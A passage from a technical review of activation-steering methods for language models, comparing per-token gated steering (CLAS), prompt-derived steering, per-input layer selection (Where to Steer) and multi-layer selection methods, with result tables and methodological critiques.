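These results raise the question of whether CLAS still steers a concept or is a small form of fine-tuning. The formula alone isn't enough to decide, because even a constant steering vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds (*Why Steering Works*, 2026). *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-1 LoRA, a fine-tuning method, as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

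In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which, for small changes, changing activations reproduces the effect of changing weights. Their trained steering, applied after each layer, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. In their simplified layer, however, fine-tuning changes only what the layer adds to the residual stream, while steering after the layer also changes what was already there.

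Hsu and colleagues reply that CLAS keeps a direction with a known meaning. To test this, they projected each prompt's last activation onto the direction and used that single number to predict whether the prompt contained the concept. In Qwen, averaged over all layers, the predictions were 96.1% accurate with CLAS's directions, 70.6% with LoRA's, 68.9% with ReFT's and 66.4% with random directions. At the best layer for each task, the gap between CLAS (98.9%) and random directions (92.4%) was much smaller.

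This reply shows that the direction can detect the concept, but the direction came from a classifier trained to do that, so it would detect the concept equally well if CLAS never used it to steer. In most tasks, the prompts with and without the concept were also the same questions in two fixed templates, so a detector could succeed by recognising the template. For toxic requests, where the prompts differed in content, accuracy was lower, at 80% to 86% depending on the model.

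A direction that detects a property also may not control it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, including using the direction of a classifier that predicted correctness. None consistently improved the answers to new questions, although the tests were small.

The random-direction test is more informative because it changes the direction and measures the effect on behaviour. For elaborate vocabulary and film reviews, it supports the claim that CLAS steers a concept. For maths, translation and C++, the learned coefficients can produce the behaviour without a meaningful direction, so CLAS there is better described as a restricted kind of fine-tuning. The restriction may still be useful, since steering towards maths with the real direction did less damage to other tasks than steering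 with a random one in all four models. Results for the other two behaviours tested were mixed.

### Combining several behaviours

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya et al., October 2026) extends CLAS to combinations of behaviours, such as answering in German and in a formal tone. Each behaviour has its own difference-of-means vector and its own gate (the paper's term for the learned function w · h + b). The method sums the behaviours' contributions at every layer.

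The evaluation tested nine models on 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour. Each answer is rated on how well it meets each requirement and, for most behaviours, on its relevance. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. For example, ratings of 100 and 20 give a score of 33.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
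| Prompting | 72.4 |
| First gate frozen, second trained with it | 78.3 |
| Gates trained jointly | 82.5 |

A gate trained alone is fitted to activations that only its own vector has changed. Adding a second vector changes those activations further, so the gate may compute an unsuitable strength. Joint training starts from the separately trained gates and adjusts them with both vectors active. Starting from random gates instead lowered the score by 11.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.3 in Llama 3.2 3B.

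The jointly trained gates are hard to interpret as amounts of two concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two strengths had the same sign in 71% of cases before joint training and 39% afterwards, across all layers and tokens. When the signs differ, the model subtracts one of the two vectors, even though the answer should show both behaviours. This fits the idea that the jointly trained gates use the directions partly as general-purpose controls.

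The lead over prompting has limits too. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the training answers for many of the behaviours, so the gates could learn from better answers than the steered model would produce from an instruction. Prompting did better when the questions were in seven languages absent from gate training. Over combinations of a language and a style, prompting scored 79, joint gates 68 and constant strengths 45.

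Gating also fails for some individual behaviours. Averaged over the nine models, steering towards informal language scored 48 with a constant strength and only 15 with a gate. On four multiple-choice knowledge tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant strengths. The gates therefore still lowered accuracy by about seven points, though this was much less than the drop with constant strengths.

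Gurgurov and colleagues say that their method avoids manual sweeps for the layer and strength. Steering at every layer does remove the choice of layer, but the search for a strength moves into training. They first find the constant strength α* that works best for a model, then train each single gate to minimise

cross-entropy + λ · average of (α − α*)²

The second term, the anchor, penalises strengths far from α*, to stop the gates from shrinking them to almost nothing. The value of α* was 0.5 for the Llama models, 3 for Qwen and 10 for Gemma. Without the anchor, the average score for single behaviours fell from 86.6 to 81.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 78.6 to 75.3 in Llama 3.2 3B. A constant strength scored 75.2 in the smaller model, so the gates had almost no advantage there without the anchor.

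The joint stage has no anchor, but it starts from gates trained with one. Gurgurov and colleagues also sweep λ and the learning rate. Hsu and colleagues trained CLAS without an anchor, but their learning rate for the offset b was five times as high for Qwen as for Llama. CLAS may therefore still need some tuning for a new model family.

### Learning coefficients from a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte also learn a strength for each token, but they try to reproduce the effect of an instruction in the prompt. They generate an answer with the instruction, then run that answer through the model with and without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token shows what the instruction changed.

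For sycophancy, the changes were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. A constant strength can't match this pattern. Suppose an instruction moves three tokens by 4, 0.2 and 2 along some direction. The best constant is about 2, half the first token's shift and ten times the second's.

Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) models use

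h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

The maximum prevents negative coefficients, so with a positive α, PSR can leave a token unsteered but can't steer it in the opposite direction, as CLAS can. PSR also trains the direction z together with w and b. One version minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those produced by the instruction. Another is trained to make the instructed answer more probable, much as CLAS is. Both versions can steer at one layer or at every layer.

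Heyman and Vandeputte tested three unwanted traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They compared constant and token-specific strengths at the same coherence, 80 out of 100, when steering at one layer and matching activations. Token-specific strengths raised the average trait score from 79 to 91 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 89 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72 to 83 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

When steering was applied at every layer, token-specific strengths lost almost all their advantage over constant ones. At the same coherence as prompting, constant strengths scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 in the same three models, and token-specific strengths scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant strength to the appropriate tokens. Trained constants at every layer did badly in Hsu and colleagues' test, but the directions in that test were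 fixed in advance. Training the direction may therefore replace some of the adaptation that CLAS gets from its coefficients.

PSR worked less well for instructions about format. With the best version, Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of these instructions, compared with 86% with prompting. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly reduced the difference in activations, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce what the prompt does. Some instructions also contained a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single steering vector can't represent different numbers. On the 500 concepts in AxBench's Gemma 2 9B set, PSR at every layer scored 1.12 out of 2, slightly above prompting at 1.08 and trained constants at 1.05.

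Hsu and colleagues object that methods like PSR lose interpretability by training the direction along with the coefficients. But PSR gives the strength a more meaningful scale, since α = 1 is meant to reproduce the instruction's effect. For the format instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte used α = 1 without tuning, but for the three traits they still searched for the α that gave the required coherence.

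## Choosing one layer for each input: Where to Steer

CLAS steers at every layer, so it doesn't need to choose one. Where to Steer (W2S), which Gadgil and colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in October, uses a small classifier to choose a single layer for each input based on the prompt. It then adds an ordinary steering vector at that layer.

Better examples for building the vector have not made fixed steering reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often the opposite effect on individual inputs, and no type was clearly best. W2S instead looks for a layer that suits each input.

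### Why two inputs can need different layers

Gadgil and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a tiny language model. It has a vocabulary of four tokens, reads one token and outputs one. The first layer represents the token as two numbers. The second transforms them and replaces any negative result with zero, as many real networks do. The third computes a score for each of the four tokens, and the model outputs the one with the highest score. With suitable weights and a suitable target behaviour, CAA works best at layer 1 when the input is the first or third token, and at layer 2 when it is the second or fourth.

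A smaller calculation shows how replacing negatives with zero can have this effect. Suppose an activation is a single number h, the second layer computes max(0, 2h), and a larger result means a stronger lean towards the target answer. The example with the behaviour has h = 0.5 and the one without it has h = −0.5, so their difference at layer 1 is 1. At layer 2 the examples become 1 and 0, so the difference is also 1. We can add this difference as the steering vector at either layer for two new inputs.

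| Input | Result without steering | Add 1 at layer 1 | Add 1 at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| h = −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the first input, layer 2 doubles whatever we add at layer 1, so steering at layer 1 is better. For the second input, steering at layer 1 raises h from −2 to −1, but layer 2 replaces negative values with zero, so the steering has no effect. Using the same layer for both inputs gives an average gain of 1, whichever layer we pick, while choosing the better layer for each input gives 1.5.

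The proof doesn't show how often this happens in a real model, which takes measurement.

### How much a perfect choice would gain

Gadgil and colleagues used 13 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had studied, with 1,000 questions each. They computed each question's steerability at every layer and compared its best layer with the fixed layer, the one with the highest average steerability for that behaviour. The fixed layer was usually 11 or 13 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 21 or 31 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

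Using the best layer for each question instead of one fixed layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 away in Qwen, which has 40. These figures come from an oracle, because computing steerability requires knowing which answer shows the behaviour. The oracle could always choose the fixed layer, so it was certain to do at least as well, but its gains didn't have to be this large.

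A practical selector can be useful without finding the best layer for every question. Steering each question at its second- or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer on average, but steering at its fourth-best did not.

### Predicting the layer from the prompt

W2S learns to make this choice from examples. For each behaviour and model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take 400 training questions and compute the steerability of each one at every layer.
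2. Label each question with the layer where its steerability is highest.
3. Convert the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with a separate, already trained model.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the label from the embedding.

For a new prompt, W2S computes the prompt's embedding, predicts a layer from it and adds that layer's steering vector. The main experiments used an OpenAI embedding model that outputs 3,072 numbers. Gadgil and colleagues also tried the steered model's own first-layer activations and BERT, an older open model. The OpenAI embeddings gave the most accurate layer predictions for every behaviour.

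Even so, the classifier was only moderately accurate, which is unsurprising given how little data it had. Even without the layers that were never best for any training question, it had to choose among about 24 layers in Llama and 35 in Qwen. The 400 training questions provided an average of about 17 examples per layer in Llama and 11 in Qwen, and some layers had only one.

One remedy is to relabel the training questions with more common layers. For example, if a question's three best layers are 9, 13 and 20, in that order, and of these layer 13 is most often the best across the dataset, the question's label changes from 9 to 13. Relabelling made the classifier more accurate and raised steerability a little further in both models.

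### Results on 13 behaviours

Gadgil and colleagues tested W2S with CAA steering vectors and with Learn-to-Steer (L2S), which predicts a different vector for each input.

In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) developed L2S for models that process images as well as text. L2S adapts the steering vector's direction and length to each input, because a safe answer can mean refusing to help with a crime or recommending an expert when someone asks for financial advice. For each training input, they appended a suitable and an unsuitable response and took the difference between the resulting activations. They then trained a small network to predict this difference from the activation at the end of the prompt, so new inputs don't need the two responses. They still chose the layer and α by hand.

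The table compares the results of the fixed layer and W2S on the test questions, averaged over the 13 behaviours. A question counts as steerable if its slope is positive. Where to Steer includes Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers, to check whether the method works at a larger scale.

| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Steerable questions, fixed layer | Steerable questions, W2S |
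|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | 2.098 | 2.363 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, CAA | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 1.888 | 2.071 | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, CAA | 0.229 | 0.985 | 52.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, L2S | 0.873 | 0.982 | 77.5% | 79.5% |

W2S improved both measures in every row. The share of steerable questions is more informative than the average slope. If the response is roughly linear, multiplying every strength by 1.2 at Llama's fixed layer would raise the average slope from 1.259 to about 1.5 without any classifier, but it would not turn a negative slope positive.

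With CAA, the share of questions on which steering failed to work as intended fell from 24.6% to 15.4% in Llama, but only from 16.7% to 14.6% in Qwen-1.5. The improvement was much larger in Qwen3-32B, where fixed-layer CAA had failed on nearly half the questions, though more than a fifth still failed.

In the two older models, changing the vector helped more than changing the layer. L2S at a fixed layer beat CAA with W2S on both measures, by a wide margin in Llama.

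### Comparison with the oracle

W2S raised CAA's average steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen-1.5, while the oracle raised it by 55% and 86%. Judging by the ratio of these gains, W2S captured about 35% of the possible gain in Llama and 14% in Qwen.

These fractions are rough because Gadgil and colleagues don't say how they averaged the oracle's gains. Suppose two behaviours have steerabilities of 0.2 and 2, and the oracle adds 0.4 to each. The separate gains are 200% and 20%, which average 110%, but the mean steerability rises from 1.1 to 1.5, a gain of only 36%. W2S's 19% and 12% are gains in the mean. If the oracle's figures are averages of separate percentages, they probably overstate the available gain in the mean, and W2S probably captured a larger share of it than these fractions indicate.

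With either method of averaging, the classifier probably misses much of the available gain. Relabelling with common layers raised CAA's steerability to 1.538 in Llama and 1.747 in Qwen, but the share of steerable questions rose by only about one point in Llama and half a point in Qwen.

### Altered prompts

To test W2S outside its training conditions, Gadgil and colleagues added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They did not retrain the classifier. The table shows the share of steerable questions under CAA, listing the fixed layer first and W2S second.

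| Added text | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 84.6% | 83.3% / 85.4% |
| Encouragement in the system prompt | 75.0% / 79.0% | 77.9% / 83.3% |
| Discouragement in the system prompt | 73.6% / 78.0% | 69.3% / 72.3% |
| Encouragement from the user | 75.3% / 78.4% | 76.8% / 80.3% |
| Discouragement from the user | 70.1% / 74.1% | 68.6% / 70.9% |

W2S kept an advantage in all eight tests with added text, and the same was true with L2S. But in Llama, the advantage fell from nine points to between three and four. The fixed layer did about as well as before in three of the four Llama tests, so most of the loss there came from the classifier's choices. In Qwen, discouraging text lowered the share by 13 points or more, whether the layer was fixed or chosen by the classifier.

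W2S also turned some negative averages positive, such as Qwen's average for openness when the user's message discouraged it. These tests added instructions around the original questions without rewording them. Rewording would be a harder test for a classifier trained on the original wording, because it can change a question's best layer.

### The layer or the answer

On two-option questions, the classifier could succeed by predicting which answer is correct, without learning anything more specific about layers. Suppose a steering vector encodes a preference for one answer word, and it pushes the model's answer to every question towards "Yes" at layer 13 and towards "No" at layer 20. Suppose also that "Yes" is the target answer for half of the questions.

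| Slope | Target answer is "Yes" | Target answer is "No" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always layer 13 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Always layer 20 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best layer for each question | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A fixed layer steers the model the wrong way on half of the questions. A classifier that predicts the target answer could choose the better layer for every question, even though neither layer's vector represents the intended behaviour.

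The target answer is often easy to predict. Eight of the 13 datasets ask the model whether it would say a statement, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. One of the statements for narcissism is "I should be entitled to any accolades which I deserve". Since the target is an absence of narcissism, an embedding of the text could well be enough to identify the target answer.

Tan and colleagues found that many steering vectors have biases of this kind, and such a bias could explain the CAA result in Qwen3-32B. A vector that mostly favoured one letter or word would have an average slope near zero and steer about half of the questions correctly. The CAA vector had an average slope of 0.229 and steered 52.4% of the questions correctly, but a vector with weak and erratic effects could also produce these figures.

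L2S may benefit more directly from the answer letter. CAA averages over questions whose target is A and questions whose target is B, which cancels much of the difference between the letters. L2S learns from each question's own difference, which still contains the target letter, so its network has to predict the letter to predict that difference well. This may be one reason L2S did so well on these datasets.

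A later experiment supports the concern, although it used a different layer selector from W2S. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) found that, in most comparisons, choosing between two fixed layer sets based on the predicted answer matched or beat ranking layers for each input.

If W2S works this way, its gains on two-option questions are real but may not carry over to ordinary text, where there is no answer letter to predict.

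### Open-ended answers

Gadgil and colleagues also tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA and safety on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of requests with safer and less safe responses. For the TruthfulQA question of why veins appear blue, the truthful answer is about how light penetrates tissue, and the false one is that blood without oxygen is blue. The score is the log-probability of the full preferred answer minus that of the full alternative, and steerability is again the slope of this score as α rises.

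This removes the letters and the "Yes" or "No", but it still compares two given answers instead of grading what the model writes. Longer answers can also produce larger slopes because the score sums contributions from all their tokens. The share of steerable inputs is therefore a better guide here too. The table gives this share for the fixed layer first and W2S second.

| Model and vector | Truthfulness | Safety |
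|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 63.8% / 64.7% | 47.7% / 55.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | 69.1% / 71.1% | 43.6% / 47.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, CAA | 62.3% / 66.6% | 66.7% / 69.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 66.5% / 65.7% | 68.8% / 69.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, CAA | 51.6% / 77.1% | 52.8% / 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, L2S | 65.2% / 66.8% | 50.7% / 52.4% |

Most gains are under five points, and several are within the margin of error. The one large gain is in truthfulness with CAA in Qwen3-32B, which rose by more than 25 points. It is the best evidence that choosing the layer can help even when the answers have no letters to exploit, but it is only one of twelve results.

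The average slopes give a more favourable impression. With L2S in Llama, W2S raised the average slope for safety from −0.059 to 0.328, so steering seems to have gone from harmful to helpful on average. But only 47.3% of the inputs had a positive slope, so the average was positive because of large effects on a minority of inputs.

The average slopes for truthfulness with CAA are weak evidence because they probably contain a copying error. The paper reports the same slopes for Llama and Qwen-1.5, 0.715 with the fixed layer and 0.830 with W2S, and the margins of error are almost identical. Two such different models are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places. The shares of steerable inputs do differ between the models.

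To check whether steering reduced capability, GPT-5.5 rated the fluency, repetition and coherence of text that the two older models wrote with α = 1. All average ratings were above 4.5 out of 5 and close to those without steering. The ratings did not cover truthfulness, safety or text written at higher strengths.

### What W2S leaves to the user

W2S doesn't choose a strength. The experiments measured the slope over a range of strengths, but users have to pick one value of α, and the best value may differ between layers. W2S also can't leave an input unsteered. If a training question has a negative slope at every layer, its label is the layer where steering does the least harm.

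Making the labels took about 7 hours per behaviour in Llama and 11 in Qwen-1.5 on one GPU, while training the classifier for CAA took less than a second. Gadgil and colleagues note that their fixed-layer baseline needed the same sweep, but the d′ shortcut of Hundia and colleagues can now find a fixed layer without a full sweep. On open-ended tasks, with vectors averaged over all response tokens, the shortcut's top three layers recovered a median of 100% of the sweep's gain. It ranks layers for a whole dataset, so it can't supply the per-question labels that W2S needs.

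W2S added about a quarter of a second per input in Llama and half a second in Qwen-1.5 with CAA. The main version also sends every prompt to OpenAI for embedding. When BERT did the embedding instead, W2S kept about two thirds of its gain in CAA's steerability in Llama and half in Qwen-1.5.

### Steering at two or three predicted layers

The classifier gives every layer a probability, so it can also select several. Gadgil and colleagues tried steering at its top two or three layers. They started with the earliest so that each later vector was added to activations that the earlier vectors had already changed. The table shows steerability on the 13 multiple-choice datasets, with the share of steerable questions in brackets.

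| Model and vector | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 1.502 (84.6%) | 1.746 (85.4%) | 1.611 (81.5%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | 2.363 (91.8%) | 1.192 (75.4%) | 1.062 (70.6%) |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, CAA | 1.675 (85.4%) | 2.094 (86.0%) | 2.061 (83.7%) |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 2.071 (91.8%) | 1.146 (80.7%) | 1.029 (73.8%) |

With CAA, steering at a second layer made the slope steeper but hardly changed how many questions were steered correctly, and adding a third layer reduced that number. With L2S, steering at a second layer roughly halved the slope. One possible reason is that L2S predicts each vector for an unsteered model, so the second vector may no longer suit activations that the first has changed. The two vectors together may also steer too strongly.

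Results differed on open-ended tasks. With L2S, steering at three layers raised the share of steerable safety inputs from 47.3% to 61.8% in Llama and from 69.2% to 75.7% in Qwen-1.5. With CAA in Llama, extra layers lowered that share from 55.9% to about 52%. The best number of layers therefore depends on the task and the vector, so it is another setting to tune.

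## Steering several layers at once

A steering vector added at one layer becomes a smaller share of the activation as the activation grows through later layers, and a later layer may partly cancel it. Steering again at later layers could make up for both effects. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) also report in *LayerNavigator* that steering a single layer brings only limited improvement.

Choosing which layers to steer together is difficult because there are so many combinations. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of layers, 4,960 sets of three and 201,376 sets of five. Testing every set of three takes 155 times as many runs as testing each layer on its own. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick a good set without testing them all.

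### One set of layers for all inputs

LayerNavigator scores each layer separately and steers at the layers with the highest scores. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, give the score of a layer as

S = D + C

D (discriminability) measures how well a layer separates the two groups of examples, much like d′. C (consistency) measures how closely the difference within each pair of examples aligns with the steering vector, the average of those differences. Suppose three pairs all differ by (2, 0) at one layer, but by (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, 0) at another. The steering vector is (2, 0) at both layers, but C is lower at the second because two of the differences there point 56 degrees away from that vector.

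LayerNavigator computes both scores from the activations that produced the steering vectors, so it needs no extra data and almost no extra computation. Sun and colleagues report better control than with earlier selection strategies. Le and Le compared LayerNavigator's first choice with the best layer from a full sweep of single layers. With difference-of-means vectors, the choice was within two layers of the best one in eight of nine combinations of model and trait, and 23 layers away in the ninth. It did worse with vectors that follow the direction in which activations vary most, missing the best layer by 7 to 16 layers on three traits in Qwen3-14B.

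Scoring layers one at a time also does not account for how interventions at different layers combine. The user still has to choose the strength and the number of layers.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) replace the ranking with a pass-or-fail test. At every layer, they compute the difference between the mean activations of two groups of examples. They keep the difference most similar to all the others as the steering direction for the whole model. They then project each group's mean activation at each layer onto this direction. A layer passes only if one projection is positive and the other negative.

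This test depends on where zero lies. Projections of 2 and −1 pass, while 5 and 2 fail, although both pairs differ by 3. An offset shared by both groups, which mean-centring would remove, can put them on the same side of zero, so the test may reject a layer that separates them well. It would also accept a layer with projections of 0.1 and −0.1, where the groups hardly differ.

At the layers that pass, Selective Steering rotates the activation instead of adding a vector. Let p be the projection onto the steering direction and q the projection onto a second direction at right angles to it. Rotation by an angle θ gives

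p′ = p cos θ − q sin θ

q′ = p sin θ + q cos θ

The rest of the activation stays the same, and so does the activation's overall length. For example, rotating p = 3 and q = 4 by 90 degrees gives p = −4 and q = 3, and both pairs have length 5.

Dang and Ngo argue that Angular Steering, the method they build on, distorts the length of activations and that these distortions accumulate from layer to layer. However, the formula they give for Angular Steering preserves length, as does their own method, Selective Steering. With a target angle of 0 degrees, Angular Steering moves (3, 4) to (5, 0), and both have length 5. The methods differ in that Selective Steering turns every activation by the same amount, which preserves differences between tokens, while Angular Steering moves every activation to the same angle.

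In tests on eight models, Selective Steering kept perplexity under a set limit at every angle tested, in 10-degree steps. Two versions of Angular Steering often exceeded the limit, especially in the smaller models. Selective Steering also kept accuracy on general benchmarks close to that of the unsteered models. Both methods preserve length, so the improvement probably comes from steering fewer layers or from the different kind of rotation. The angle replaces α but still needs a sweep.

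*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one score to choose both where to steer and how strongly. It trains a small network for each attention head or layer that compresses activations into entries from a learned codebook. The score measures how well these entries distinguish responses that show the behaviour from responses that violate it. REAL is more likely to steer heads or layers with higher scores, and the score also affects how strongly it steers them. On truthfulness, REAL improved on ITI by an average of 20% in relative terms (for example, a rise from 40% to 48%). The method assumes that the places where a behaviour is easiest to detect are also good places to control it.

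### Searching every triple for each input

Nelwan and Wicaksono measured how much more control is possible when each input gets its own set of layers. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers. The inputs were yes/no questions about six traits, including conscientiousness and a desire to create allies. For each trait, they built CAA vectors from 700 questions, used 200 to choose layers and train predictors, and tested on the other 100. When steering K layers, they set α at each layer to either 1 or 1/√K.

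Their measure, lift, is the increase in the probability of the answer that matches the trait, in percentage points. If the unsteered model already gives that answer a probability of 99% or more, steering can add at most one point. This was true of 42% of the test questions for Llama and 80% for Aya, so the main results cover the remaining 350 and 120 questions, respectively.

The exhaustive search and greedy selection are both oracles. The exhaustive search tries all 4,960 triples of layers on each question and keeps the best one. Greedy selection needs only 32 runs per question because it steers one layer at a time, then takes the three layers with the largest individual lifts. If four layers give lifts of 12, 10, 9 and 3 points, it picks the first three without checking how they work together.

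On the full test sets, the exhaustive search beat greedy selection by at most 2.6 points. Greedy selection works this well because the layers' effects hardly depend on one another. The effect of steering two layers together differed from the sum of their separate effects by well under one point on average. The vectors at layers 13 to 19, where most of the effective layers lie, are about 50 degrees apart on average, which is close for directions in 4,096 dimensions, so one of these layers can often replace another. The two methods often chose different triples with nearly the same lift.

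A third layer was often unnecessary. In one-third of the triples that the exhaustive search chose for Llama, and 61% of those for Aya, one layer was near the bottom of the network and had almost no effect.

### Predicting the layers from the prompt

Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a ranker on the individual lifts of all 32 layers to avoid needing the correct answer at test time. Like W2S, it starts from an embedding of the prompt, which it compresses to 25 numbers. A small neural network then converts these into a score for each layer. Unlike W2S, which learns only which layer was best for each training question, the ranker also learns which layers were nearly as good.

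A second classifier uses the same 25 numbers to predict whether "Yes" or "No" is the answer that matches the trait. Nelwan and Wicaksono use this prediction to decide how many layers to steer:

1. Steer at the top-ranked layer and measure how much the probability of the predicted answer rises.
2. Add the next layer in the ranking and measure again.
3. Stop if the extra layer adds less than 0.1 points. Also stop if the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" falls below 30%, or drops by more than 30 points in one step, because the model may then be losing the answer format.
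4. Use the number of layers that gave the largest rise.

If steering one layer raises the probability by 20 points, two layers by 31 and three by 30, the rule uses two. It tries up to five layers when the model already favours the predicted answer and up to three otherwise. On average, it used 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Over all test questions, the rule raised the probability by 8.8 points, compared with 8.6 for always steering three layers. Selecting the layers took 76 milliseconds per prompt in Llama.

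Five of the rule's six hand-set constants hardly affected the lift. The sixth is the layer limit for questions on which the model leans the other way. Raising it from one layer to three, the largest value tried, increased the average lift from 14.5 to 20.8 points.

The table compares the methods with three layers and α = 1, without the stopping rule. It gives the lift in points on questions with room for improvement, averaged over the six traits.

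| Method | Needs the correct answer at test time | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator | No | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best single triple on the training questions | No | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Ranker | No | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed triples, one for each predicted answer | No | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Greedy selection | Yes | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Exhaustive search | Yes | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Averaged over the traits, the ranker achieved 93% of the exhaustive search's lift in Llama and 66% in Aya. The Aya figure is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%. It includes 24% on cognitive enhancement, which had 17 usable questions, and 96% on the desire to create allies, which had eight. In Aya, the ranker also did no better than using a single triple for all inputs.

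LayerNavigator worked on every trait in Llama, but in Aya it lowered the probability of the matching answer by 5.6 to 9.1 points on three of the six traits. The samples were small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the probability also fell for the same three traits on the larger set of training questions. A layer can therefore separate the examples clearly and consistently and still be a poor place to steer.

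Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated the comparison on all 135 traits in the collection. Depending on the strength and number of layers, the ranker beat LayerNavigator on 132 to 135 traits in Llama and 122 to 128 in Aya. They also trained a ranker on five of the six main traits and tested it on the sixth. In Llama, it achieved a median of 88% of the lift from a ranker trained on the tested trait. In Aya, the average lift fell from 13.8 to 6.6 points. The new trait still needed its own steering vectors and answer classifier.

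### Routing by the predicted answer

Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested how much of the gain comes from predicting the answer, the concern raised above about W2S. They chose one fixed triple for questions whose matching answer is "Yes" and another for questions where it is "No". For a new question, their routing method chooses between the triples using only the answer classifier's prediction.

With the same stopping rule, routing matched or beat the ranker in 19 of 24 cases, 8 of 12 in Llama and 11 of 12 in Aya. The cases covered two models, six traits and two settings of α. Always steering three layers gave a similar result, and the ranker beat it in only four Llama cases and no Aya cases. The 24 cases aren't independent, because the two settings of α used the same questions.

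Routing's one advantage in this comparison was that it needed fewer steered runs. The ranker's training data took 6,400 runs per case, while finding the two best triples took 992,000. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried a version of the search that takes the three best individual layers for each answer and needs only 6,400 runs. It beat the ranker in all 12 Aya cases but lost to it in 8 of the 12 Llama cases. The ranker is therefore a reasonable choice for Llama when computing time is limited.

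Another experiment seems to favour choosing layers for each input. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each question with the best triple for a different question that had the same correct answer. This gave a lower lift than the question's own best triple for every trait in both models. The difference averaged about 3.5 points in Llama and 7 in Aya.

The direction of this result was guaranteed, as with the W2S oracle, so only the size of the gap is informative. The result does show that questions with the same answer can have different best layers.

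But a triple borrowed from one question is a weak baseline. The triples used for routing were chosen to work well on average over many questions with the same answer. The exhaustive search beat these by only 2.4 points in Llama and 0.9 in Aya, which is the most that any choice of three layers per input could have added at α = 1. About half of the gap in Llama came from the desire to create allies, the trait on which the answer classifier was least accurate. The best layers vary between inputs, but on these questions most of the useful variation depends on whether the answer is "Yes" or "No".

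This also limits the lifts as evidence that steering is useful. The classifier predicted the matching answer correctly in 96.6% of test cases. A program that printed the classifier's prediction without running the language model would do about as well on these questions as the best steered model. Steering is worth using only if it also changes the model's free-form text.

### Answers and explanations

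Nelwan and Wicaksono studied this by asking the models to explain their answers while still steering them. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, judged each explanation. The table shows how often an explanation was coherent, agreed with the answer and endorsed the trait. All the steering methods used three layers.

| Method | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.5% | 34.4% |
| LayerNavigator | 65.0% | 41.0% |
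| Ranker | 64.0% | 44.9% |
| Exhaustive search | 58.4% | 34.6% |

The ranker's lead over LayerNavigator disappeared in Llama and could have been due to chance in Aya. The exhaustive search, which gives the largest possible lift, did worse than both in Llama and had almost no effect in Aya. When the model already gives the matching answer a probability near 1, the exhaustive search tends to pick layers that have no effect, which probably leaves the explanation unsteered too. Choosing layers by their effect on one word is therefore a poor way to find layers that change a whole answer.

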